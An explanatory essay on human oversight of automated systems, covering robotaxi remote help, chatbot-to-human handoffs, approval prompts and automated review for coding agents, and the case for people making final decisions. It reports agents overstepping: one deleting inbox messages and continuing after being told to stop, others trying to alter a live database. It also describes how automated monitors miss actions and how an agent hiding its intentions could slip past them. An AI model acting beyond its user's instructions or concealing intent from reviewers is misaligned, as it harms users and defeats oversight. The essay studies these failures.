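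Federal officials are raising safety concerns about driverless cars while also speeding up their deployment. On 8 July 2026 NHTSA warned developers of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Later that month California congressman Kevin Mullin introduced a bill to set national standards on the problem (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026). On 30 July NHTSA announced measures to speed up deployment. It allowed Zoox to put up to 2,500 robotaxis a year into commercial service for two years, and began updating its guidance on several subjects, including remote assistance (Mondaq, *Green Lights And Red Flags*, 2026). There is still no federal standard for how many remote helpers a company needs or how quickly they must answer.

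A bill that was before a Washington, DC, council committee in November would let the city set ratios of remote operators to cars and limit the operators' hours, as Rogers (2026) explains in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*. Driverless taxis could start there by 2028, with a limit of 800 across all companies, according to FOX 5 DC's *Updated DC bill aims to regulate autonomous vehicles by 2028*.

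Waymo's fleet grew by about half between February and November, from 3,000 cars to 4,488. The November figure is the number of cars in a recall reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). At February's ratio of helpers to cars, a fleet of that size would have about 105 helpers on duty.

### When the car doesn't ask

A helper who responds only to requests can't correct a car that never sends one. Several incidents in November 2026 look like failures of this kind, although neither Waymo nor the regulators have said publicly whether the cars asked for help.

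On 5 November three driverless Waymos drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, in San Francisco, another tried to get past a "traffic break", in which highway patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the first traffic break he encountered confused him, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police because it seemed obvious what they wanted.

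California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an imminent hazard because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working, including in May. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in every city the same day. Waymo pointed out that the recent construction-zone incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

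Waymo then filed two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on a remedy on 20 November. The other concerns police officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed an officer's signals until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this second recall on 6 November. The company is still testing on freeways outside California's driverless ban, with trained staff behind the wheel.

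## When a call-centre bot transfers the caller

Either the bot or the customer can start an escalation, the transfer of a customer from a bot to a human worker. A bot that misreads a customer may never request help, just as a driverless car may not when it misreads a construction zone, but the customer often notices the mistake and can ask for a person.

### What sets off a transfer

Companies typically program a bot to transfer a customer in five situations:

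- It doesn't recognise the request. A customer writes that her parcel "came but it's next door's", and the bot's best guess at her meaning falls below a confidence threshold.
- It keeps failing. She rephrases the question, gets the same answer, and a counter transfers her after the second or third attempt.
- The request needs an action beyond its authority. It may refund £50 but not £500.
- She seems frustrated. Software scores each message for anger or disappointment.
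- She asks for a person.

The refund limit and a customer's demand for a transfer are the most clear-cut of these triggers, though both still require the bot to understand what the customer wants. Customers usually show frustration only after something has gone wrong, and polite ones may never show it. If the bot recognises a question but gives a plausible wrong answer, the call may not set off any of the five triggers.

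When a bot transfers a caller, it should pass on to the worker her confirmed identity, a short statement of the problem, the steps already tried and anything it promised her. Otherwise, the bank's caller whose father has died has to go through the security checks again, explain the death again, and perhaps listen to the instructions that didn't help the first time. The worker should also get the transcript, because a summary written by the bot can repeat the bot's misunderstanding.

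### Predicting the right moment

Research on handoffs from bots to people dates back to 2018, according to *Causal Inference for Chatting Handoff* (Zhong, Qin and colleagues, 2022). The early systems learned by trial and error when to involve people. *Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) instead framed the decision of when to transfer as a task on which researchers could train and compare models. In this task, models label each message in a conversation as "normal" or "transferable".

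The researchers collected 7,500 conversations about clothing and make-up from Taobao, a shopping site owned by Alibaba. Five experts labelled the messages. A message counted as transferable if the customer asked for a person, got an unsatisfactory answer or expressed negative feelings. The experts could also mark a message that repeated an earlier one.

About 19% of the messages had labels marking them as points where a person might help, but 93% of the conversations contained at least one such message. If a company had transferred every customer at the first labelled message, the bot would have completed only 7% of these conversations alone. A manager still has to decide when a person's help is worth the cost.

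The model compared each message with earlier ones to detect repetition. It also scored emotional tone and signs of difficulty, such as rare words. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flagged messages that were flagged correctly with the share of messages needing a flag that it caught, was 67% on conversations about clothing and 69% on those about make-up. The best competing model scored 62% on each. Removing the repetition check lowered the score by 3.5 points on clothing and 5.5 on make-up. Removing the emotion score lowered it by only 1 and 3.6 points, so repetition was the more useful signal in these conversations. Repetition may also appear earlier, since people often rephrase a question before they get angry, but the experiment didn't test that.

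F1 treats a transfer one message early as a complete mistake, so Liu and colleagues devised a score that gives partial credit. For a transfer that is $d$ messages away from the right one, the score is

$$e^{-d^2/(2T^2(1+\lambda))} \text{ if early}, \qquad e^{-d^2/(2T^2(1-\lambda))} \text{ if late}.$$

Here $T$ sets the tolerance for mistimed transfers, and $\lambda$ sets whether the customer's experience matters more than the worker's time. With $T=1$ and $\lambda=0$, a transfer one message early or late scores 0.61. With $\lambda=0.5$, which favours the customer, the early transfer scores 0.72 and the late one 0.37.

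### The Alibaba experiment

A well-timed transfer is useful only if the worker can then solve the customer's problem. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, May 2026) reports a field experiment on this at Taobao. Alibaba randomly divided 647 customer service workers into two groups by employee ID. From 15 to 31 August 2024, 302 of them supervised an AI system that could hold a conversation and resolve a problem by itself, while the other 345 handled every chat without it. The first two weeks of August, before any of them used the system, provided a baseline.

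The data cover 680,676 chats. Only 39,432 (5.8%) were "AI-eligible", meaning they concerned standardised problems the system could attempt. People handled the other 641,244 from start to finish in both groups. The experiment therefore tested handoffs on a small set of fairly routine cases.

Each AI-eligible chat in the treatment group had a human supervisor, who could watch it while handling other chats. Workers had about three chats open at a time. One algorithm monitored whether the request had moved beyond what the system could do, and another monitored the customer's messages for frustration. Either could transfer the chat to the supervisor. The supervisor could also take over without an alert, and then had to finish the chat.

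In one transcript, a customer was refunded only 598 of the 653 she had paid for a product. The AI system replied that it had checked the refund and found no problem. The worker who took over found that she hadn't claimed a service fee, then refunded the rest. The system's answer may have been accurate about the refund it checked, but it didn't address her complaint.

Across all chats, the AI system made service about 3% faster but didn't clearly change customer ratings or repeat contacts about the same problem within seven days. AI-eligible chats became about 16% shorter, but their ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Chats that people handled alone became slightly shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Workers with the AI system switched away from these chats less often, so they probably gave them more attention.

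Repeat contacts in AI-eligible chats rose by 2.3 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was 2.5 points and statistically significant. The system may have left slightly more problems unsolved.

### Which handoffs worked

Wang and colleagues then compared 11,069 chats that began with the AI system with similar chats that people handled alone:

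| What happened | Chats | Chat length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm transferred a technical problem | 4,879 | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm transferred a frustrated customer | 954 | +40.8% | +6.0 points | −0.928 |
| Worker took over without an alert | 1,362 | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| AI system finished alone | 3,874 | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.858 |

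The percentages for chat length are changes on a logarithmic scale, so they understate increases and overstate decreases. The 19.1% increase is really about 21%, the 40.8% increase about 50%, and the 64.6% decrease about 48%.

When a person took over after a technical failure, the quality of service did not drop, but a chat that would have lasted eight minutes with a person from the start took about 100 seconds longer. After an emotional escalation, the customer was less satisfied and more likely to come back with the same problem.

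The ratings alone are weak evidence that workers handled angry customers badly. Customers also gave much lower ratings when the AI system finished the chat alone, although they came back no more often than customers served by people. Some of the drop after emotional escalations may therefore reflect dislike of the AI system. The six-point rise in repeat contacts is better evidence that problems remained unsolved.

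The comparison between types of escalation is also less reliable than the overall results. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to use the AI system, but customers did not become angry at random. Wang and colleagues matched each chat to one from the other group on factors including the type of problem, the worker's record, and the tone and urgency of the customer's first message. This matching can't identify customers who open politely but would have become angry with anyone. The algorithm picks them out during the conversation, and the matched chats may contain few of them. Some of the 0.928-point drop could therefore come from the customers rather than the handoff.

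### Timing and effort

Emotional escalations tended to come late in the conversation, when customers were already quite upset. Technical escalations and takeovers that workers initiated came earlier. Wang and colleagues conclude that early intervention keeps a problem fixable. Repeat contacts support this, since they rose by 6 points when the algorithm transferred frustrated customers and fell by about 3 when a worker stepped in first. The 0.4-point difference in ratings is less convincing because only a few hundred of these customers left a rating, and it could be due to chance. Workers also chose which chats to take over, and may have chosen the ones they could save. A direct test would randomly vary how early the algorithm transfers a frustrated customer.

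Workers also put less effort into emotional escalations. They sent an average of 8.9 messages after taking over, compared with 10.0 after a technical escalation. Wang and colleagues used a language model to rate what the workers wrote, and checked a sample against human ratings. Workers were less likely to take the initiative with frustrated customers (44% of chats, compared with 58%). They also asked fewer useful questions and offered weaker solutions, but showed about as much empathy as in other escalations.

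Wang and colleagues suggest that workers try less hard when they think a conversation is beyond saving. Workers may instead have fewer questions left to ask after a long conversation. They accounted for only 43% of the exchanges in emotional escalations, against 65% in technical ones, but this is partly because the AI system had handled more of the conversation before the transfer.

The pay scheme may have made things worse. Workers earned a fixed amount per chat, and good ratings raised their pay for ordinary chats but apparently not for AI-eligible ones. A worker with three chats open had little financial reason to spend an extra ten minutes on an angry customer the AI system had failed to help. The same pay applied to technical escalations, so it can't explain why those went better. But a company could change its pay scheme more easily than it could change how people react to anger.

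Alibaba could instead have specialists supervise the AI system, and they might notice trouble sooner. But they would spend their days with customers the system had already failed, which is exhausting, and would slowly lose their everyday knowledge, as Bainbridge's plant operators did. Jobs that combine supervision with ordinary chats preserve that knowledge and seem to improve the chats that people handle alone. Wang and colleagues don't recommend one arrangement for every company.

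### Why companies avoid handoffs

A company saves money whenever its bot doesn't transfer a customer to a person. Suppose each transfer adds £5 to the cost of a conversation. If 300 out of 1,000 customers need a person, transferring them all costs £1,500. If the company hides the option to speak to someone and 100 of those 300 give up, it saves £500.

Containment, the share of contacts that end without a transfer, also improves in this example, from 70% to 80%. Many companies track this measure, but it counts a customer who gave up as a success. Tracking repeat contacts reveals some of these failures but misses customers who never come back.

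Research on handoffs can have the same bias. Zhong and colleagues added labour cost to the training of transfer models, and measured waste as the share of a model's mistakes that were unnecessary transfers. Suppose a model makes 50 unnecessary transfers and misses 50 customers who need a person, so its waste is 50%. If it misses 100 more, it serves customers worse, but its waste falls to 25%. A company that tracked only waste could therefore mistake a worse model for a better one. Zhong and colleagues also reported overall accuracy, which stayed about the same in their tests on the Taobao data.

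Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is a well-known example of a firm that automated much of its customer service and then partly reversed the change. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It said that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, and that it expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people for customer service again and promised that customers would always be able to reach a person.

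Klarna kept using the assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million. After the change, the company held that AI should handle most routine enquiries while people remained available to customers who wanted them. The figures come from Klarna, which had reason to impress investors, and they don't measure how many customers the earlier policy had let down.

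In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by the consultancy Gartner, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common concern was that it would become harder to reach a person. Gartner also surveyed 163 customer service managers in March 2025 and reported that 95% planned to keep human agents. These answers don't show what customers and companies actually do. Customers may still be happy to use a bot that works, and a company can keep human agents but make them hard to find.

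### Who answers for the bot's mistake

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which didn't allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information the chatbot had provided. The tribunal rejected this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot, and found that Moffatt couldn't have been expected to check one against the other. It ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812, including C$651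 in damages.

None of the usual triggers would clearly have prevented this mistake. The chatbot had an answer to the question, and Moffatt had no reason to be frustrated or to ask for a person until the airline refused his claim. A rule that sends every question about bereavement to a worker might have helped, if the worker knew the policy.

The case also shows that a company can be answerable for a decision even when no person took part in the conversation. The tribunal's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but the principle seems sound, because Air Canada chose to use the chatbot and could correct it. Liability gives companies a reason to transfer risky questions to a person, though a fairly weak one when the sums are small, since few customers will go to a tribunal over a few hundred dollars.

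### Rights to reach a person

Spain has gone further and given customers a right to reach a person whether or not the bot can handle the request. Its Act 10/2025 bans automated answering as the only form of customer service, according to the official state gazette (BOE, 2025). A customer who contacts a company by phone or online must be able to ask for a person at any point, and that person must reply in real time. If she is dissatisfied, she can ask for a supervisor. The company may not cut her off because the wait is long.

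The Act covers essential services such as energy, water, post and passenger transport, whatever the size of the company. It also covers other businesses that sell mainly to consumers if they have at least 250 workers, a turnover above €50 million or a balance sheet above €43 million. The company has to prove that it complies.

Companies must answer 95% of requests for a person "on average" within three minutes. This could mean that 95% of customers each wait less than three minutes, or only that their average wait is less than three minutes. Under the second reading, half of them could wait five minutes if the other half got through at once. The rule limits only the wait, so a company could meet it by quickly connecting customers to workers who know nothing about the conversation with the bot. A separate provision requires a reference number that lets customers track a complaint.

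The Act entered into force on 28 December 2025. Its binding provision gives companies twelve months to adapt, although the preamble mentions six. Clifford Chance's *Legal bites on consumer protection in Spain (I)* (2026) puts the end of this period at 27 December 2026, and KPMG's *Regulación de los servicios de atención a la clientela (Ley 10/2025)* (2026) puts it at 28 December. Companies are therefore still in the adaptation period for most of December 2026, and it is too early to know whether the Act works.

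Phone and internet companies have a weaker duty. Under an amendment to Spain's telecommunications law, they may use automated answering as long as they guarantee personal service "in the last instance", and customers have no right to speak to a supervisor. Banks and insurers also follow their own sector's rules first, and the Act applies to whatever those rules don't cover.

Consumers in the EU who make financial contracts at a distance, such as taking out a loan online, can request human intervention if the company uses online tools such as chatbots or automated advice. This right comes from Directive 2023/2673, which has applied since 19 June 2026. It mainly covers the period before the customer signs, when she may need someone to explain the contract. After that, it applies only in justified cases. The EU's data protection law gives people a separate right to contest some fully automated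 decisions.

A broader right could come from the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission has been preparing. Consumer groups want it to include access to a person in customer service. In its work programme, the Commission scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026, but it can become law only after the European Parliament and the member states agree on it. So in December 2026, someone whose new washing machine breaks down still has no general EU right to discuss it with a person at the shop that sold it.

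## AI agents that stop to ask for approval

An AI agent carries out tasks of several steps by using software tools, so it can do harm directly, whereas a call-centre bot's wrong answer usually does harm only when the customer relies on it. The best-studied agents write software. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read and change a developer's files and run commands on her computer. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes incidents in which an agent went beyond what the user intended, for example by trying to change a live database. Developers therefore make the agent stop and wait for a person's approval before certain actions.

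### How an approval prompt works

Suppose a developer asks an agent to speed up the checkout page of an online shop. The agent reads the code, edits a few files, and then proposes deleting a database table that it considers unused. The software pauses before running the command and shows it to her. She can approve it, refuse it, or change it, for instance by having the agent make a backup first. If she refuses, the agent looks for another way to do the job.

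Fixed rules cover most actions, so the agent doesn't have to ask for approval each time. Claude Code can always read and search files, because this changes nothing. Codex works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and needs approval only for actions that reach outside it. A second AI model can judge the actions that the rules don't cover. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to delete the job with the most similar name. The second model should block this, because the job may belong to somebody else.

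Some products let people edit an action as well as approve it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Amazon's Bedrock Agents asks the person only to confirm straightforward actions. For others, it returns control to the person, who can change the details or add information before the agent acts.

### Prompts and questions

A rule or a second model triggers an approval prompt whether or not the agent is in doubt, but the agent asks a clarifying question only if it recognises that its instructions are unclear. An agent told to "tidy up the old reports" may ask which reports the user means, or it may guess. If it guesses, the user sees only a request to delete 40 files, with no sign that the agent guessed which ones. Clarifying questions therefore have the same weakness as confidence thresholds, because both rely on a signal from the system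 whose judgment is in doubt.

Telling an agent to ask first doesn't ensure that it will. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. A rule enforced by separate software would have held the first deletion until she approved it.

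### What the developers' figures show

Most data on how people use approval prompts comes from the companies that sell the agents. The largest study is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). New users of Claude Code had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

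Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise agents, but by watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that these users catch dangerous actions. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17%). None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which need more guidance. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that developers who watch and interrupt an agent check its approval requests less closely, so one kind of supervision may partly replace the other.

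The agent stopped itself more often than people stopped it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which Anthropic says suggests that it can partly recognise when it is uncertain. Many of these stops had little to do with risk. The agent stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. Anthropic used Claude to sort the reasons, and acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

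In April 2026, OpenAI published figures on a typical 10,000 actions by Codex inside the company (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone under manual approval, but OpenAI had a second AI agent review them instead. It approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven and stopped to ask the user about the other three.

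### Why approval weakens

A careful human approver who spent 20 seconds on each of the 720 requests would need four hours, and only about 1% of the requests would be worth refusing. The work resembles Mackworth's vigilance task, except that she also has her own job to do.

People who face this many prompts may develop approval fatigue and start approving requests without paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and suggests that many are clicking by reflex. That rate alone doesn't prove inattention. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 99% of requests, and an attentive person might do the same if nearly all of them were harmless.

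In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt partway through each tester's coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, so developers on real projects may be more careful. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked through them fastest from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop.

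Independent research on working developers suggests the same, though it relies on self-reports. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

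People catch a much larger share of dangerous requests when such requests are common. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, purchases and similar errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve each action separately stopped roughly 60% of these, over four times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The comparison is loose because the tasks and participants were different, and Yan's participants had judged some example actions beforehand. Still, people who have just refused some requests have a reason to read the next one.

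A prompt may also leave out what the approver needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the relevant information may not be in the proposed action. Emailing a spreadsheet to a supplier is harmless unless the agent copied staff salaries into it an hour earlier. To notice this, the approver would have to read back through a long record of the agent's actions.

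### The case that agents push people out

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that supervising an agent gradually destroys the abilities that supervision requires. They see this as a deeper problem than tired people approving requests too quickly.

Their argument starts from the user's two roles. She wants the task finished but is also supposed to police the agent, and each approval brings her closer to finishing. The agent produces plans, explanations and actions faster than she can read them, so she relies on shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As in Bainbridge's irony, the user also loses practice and familiarity with the code because she no longer does the work.

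AI agents that ask for approval add a danger that the plants Bainbridge described didn't have. Companies may use people's approvals to train or evaluate the next version of an agent. If tired people approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, training will favour such summaries, and people will check carefully even less often. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't claim to have observed it.

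Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people stop reading prompts properly, but the evidence for a lasting loss of skill is more indirect. It includes studies of automation in other fields, developers' own accounts, and an experiment that found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, a task quite different from supervising an agent. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. None of the studies it cites followed agent supervisors for years and tested whether they got worse at the underlying work.

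Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines. They argue that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks her to authorise actions partway through a plan. They also doubt that fuller explanations would solve the problem, because people rarely study them and the explanations can be wrong.

The proposed remedies change the supervisor's job as well as the software. An agent could present related changes together, so that the supervisor judges a whole piece of work at once. She could write down her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could rotate staff, schedule regular work without AI, and stop rewarding sheer output. They could also measure attention directly, which approval rates can't do, by planting known errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them, much as Anthropic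 did once in its experiment.

### Fewer stops and automated first review

Developers of agents mostly accept that constant approval prompts fail, and they propose asking people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) explains why by treating a reviewer's attention as limited. A system that sends her 500 actions a day can therefore be less safe than one that sends her five.

Suppose an agent takes ten dangerous actions in a day. One system refers 500 actions to a reviewer, including all ten dangerous ones. With that many to read, she catches only 15% of the dangerous actions, or 1.5 on average. Another system refers only 20 actions, including six of the dangerous ones. The reviewer reads these carefully and catches 60% of the six, or 3.6 on average. The earlier calculation of the best referral threshold assumed that a reviewer's error rate stays the same however many cases she gets.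 If her error rate rises with the number of cases, the best threshold results in fewer referrals.

Asking for approval at better moments may also help. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may reject many plans over taste rather than danger, but they are evidently reading them. *From Delegation to Action Approval* recommends that agents confirm the goal before they start, and that developers keep prompts for risky actions and make mistakes easy to undo.

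Reducing the number of prompts isn't enough by itself to help people stop excessive actions. Yan also tested standing rules, in which people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending messages, deleting things and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions that people stopped also fell, by 20 percentage points. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and then approved most of the excessive actions when the agent asked. The whole exercise had only 18 actions, so there was little fatigue for the rules to relieve.

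The larger change is automated first review, in which a second model checks the agent's actions and involves a person only in exceptional cases. Since 14 August 2026 this has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's individual and team plans. The reviewing model receives the user's requests and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions go back to a person.

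In Anthropic's experiment, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the human testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had let through. Having both review every command would have raised the share blocked by about half a percentage point. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In the cases it missed, it had usually recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic warned at the time that automated review doesn't replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

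Evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. But users chose their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may be doing riskier work. Anthropic also benefits commercially when agents run longer without stopping.

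### What people no longer see

Automated first review saves people's attention by having another system decide which actions they need to see. In OpenAI's example, people were asked about three actions in 10,000. If the reviewer wrongly approved one of the other 713 actions, people would not be alerted, and it never examined the 9,280 inside the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues warn that an agent hiding its intentions could make a request look harmless or act within the sandbox. The reviewer and the agent may also miss the same problems, since both are AI models from the same company.

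Developers use the same kind of filtering when they later check their own agents' activity. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, calculate from Anthropic's reports that its automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and that people read about 50 of them. Other AI systems choose and summarise those 50, so staff can judge them well and still learn little about the rest.

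A company can reduce this dependence with random checks like those described earlier for confidence thresholds. Reading one in 20 of the 713 approved actions would take a person a little over an hour, at two minutes each. Only 20% of the developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* logged or audited their agents' actions.

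## The argument that AI should inform and people should decide

When a second AI model reviews an agent's actions, people stay out of nearly every decision. Many lawmakers want the reverse for decisions such as refusing a loan, denying medical treatment or firing a weapon. An AI system may analyse the case and recommend an answer, but a person must decide. The argument for this combines five claims:

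- A person may know relevant facts that the system's data leave out.
- People and machines make different errors, so each can catch some of the other's.
- Someone must be able to give reasons for the decision and answer for it.
- The person it affects must be able to contest it.
- Some decisions weigh values against each other, and no measure of accuracy can settle how.

The claims about missing facts and different errors concern competence, so they can weaken as systems improve. The other three mostly concern accountability and still hold even if the system becomes very accurate, but they don't always require a person to be involved in every case.

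### Facts that the data leave out

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when nobody looks for a missing fact. From 2015 the government used software to find people who had claimed too much in benefits. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records often gave only an annual total, so the software spread that total evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 between July and December, lost her job, and claimed benefits from January. The software would assign her A$1,000 of pay in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and calculate that she owed money. Staff had previously checked such cases, for instance by asking employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the debt. The government conceded in 2019 that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful, and in 2020 it announced refunds of A$721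 million.

Robodebt used simple arithmetic rather than a trained model, but a very capable model given the same yearly totals would also have lacked the dates. The psychologist Paul Meehl described a similar case, in which a formula's prediction about a man's evening fails because its data doesn't include his broken leg.

This claim is weaker when an organisation collects the missing fact. An agency that received pay data every fortnight would have had little need to phone the employer. Other facts come out only in conversation, such as a borrower's reason for missing three payments. The claim also assumes that the person deciding can find out more than the system has. A reviewer who sees the same record and has no time to ring anyone usually can't.

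### Errors that differ

A reviewer can also help without extra facts if her mistakes differ from the system's. But she will sometimes overrule a correct answer, and this matters more as the system improves.

Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 cases wrong. A reviewer checks them all, corrects 60% of the wrong answers and spoils 3% of the right ones. She removes 30 errors and adds about 28, so her work changes almost nothing. If the next version of the system makes only 20 errors, she removes 12 and adds 29, and the total rises from 20 to 37. In general, if the system's error rate is $e$, the reviewer corrects a share $c$ of its errors and spoils a share $f$ of its right answers, review reduces the number of errors only when

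$$e > \frac{f}{c+f}.$$

Here that is just under 5%. Experiments have often found the same pattern, with people and AI together doing worse than the better of the two alone.

The formula counts all errors equally. If wrongly refusing a treatment is ten times as bad as wrongly paying for one, an organisation can have people review only the refusals. Reviewers then can't overturn a correct approval.

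### Reasons, responsibility and appeal

A bank that predicts defaults more accurately still hasn't given a refused mortgage applicant an explanation or a hearing. It may be true that applicants like her default more often, but she can't learn from that whether the bank misread her tax return.

The claims about giving reasons and contesting decisions support giving applicants access to a person, which is different from having a person make every decision. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and has 100 hours of staff time to spend on them. If staff must decide every application, they can spend 36 seconds on each. If software makes the first decision and 200 applicants appeal, staff can spend half an hour on each appeal. A refused applicant with a good case may well prefer a half-hour appeal to a 36-second first decision by a person.

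Appeals only help people who know they can appeal and have the time and confidence to do it. Many people who received Robodebt notices simply paid. An appeal is also useless if the harm happens first, as when an insurer delays urgent surgery or a missile hits the wrong building. The case for involving a person before the decision is therefore strongest when the decision can't be undone. Holding an organization responsible afterward has the same limit. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* held the airline responsible for its chatbot's answer although no employee had approved it, but compensation is a poor remedy when someone has died.

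### Values that accuracy can't settle

Suppose lending software assesses two groups of 1,000 applicants. In group A, 400 would default, and in group B, 100 would. The software performs equally well in both groups on two measures, identifying 75% of the people who would default and being right about 75% of the people it rejects. It therefore rejects 400 people in group A, 100 of them wrongly, and 100 people in group B, 25 of them wrongly. But group A contains 600 reliable borrowers and group B contains 900, so a reliable borrower has a 17% chance of rejection in group A and a 3% chance in group B.

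The bank could equalise those chances, but a rejection would then be better evidence of default in one group than in the other. As long as the groups default at different rates and the software makes some mistakes, the bank can't equalise everything. Better predictions reduce the conflict, but someone still has to choose between the two kinds of fairness.

A person has to make that choice, but usually only once. The bank's board, a regulator or a legislature can set the policy, and a loan officer who made her own choice for each applicant would treat similar people differently. Other value judgments have to be made case by case. Only the patient can say how much a longer life is worth to her compared with a less painful one, and a judge may have to decide how far an offender's care for a disabled parent should reduce a sentence. Training data can't contain the right answer in these cases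 because there isn't one until the person decides.

### A signature without judgment

Requiring a person to decide can add delay and cost without adding any judgment. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If the figures are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours on all the requests, compared with the 25,000 hours they would have needed to spend five minutes on each.

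*AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) questions the assumption that having a person review the output preserves accountability. The 1.2-second denial is a good reason to doubt it. The insurer could name the doctor who signed the denial as the responsible person, but she couldn't have given the patient any reasons of her own.

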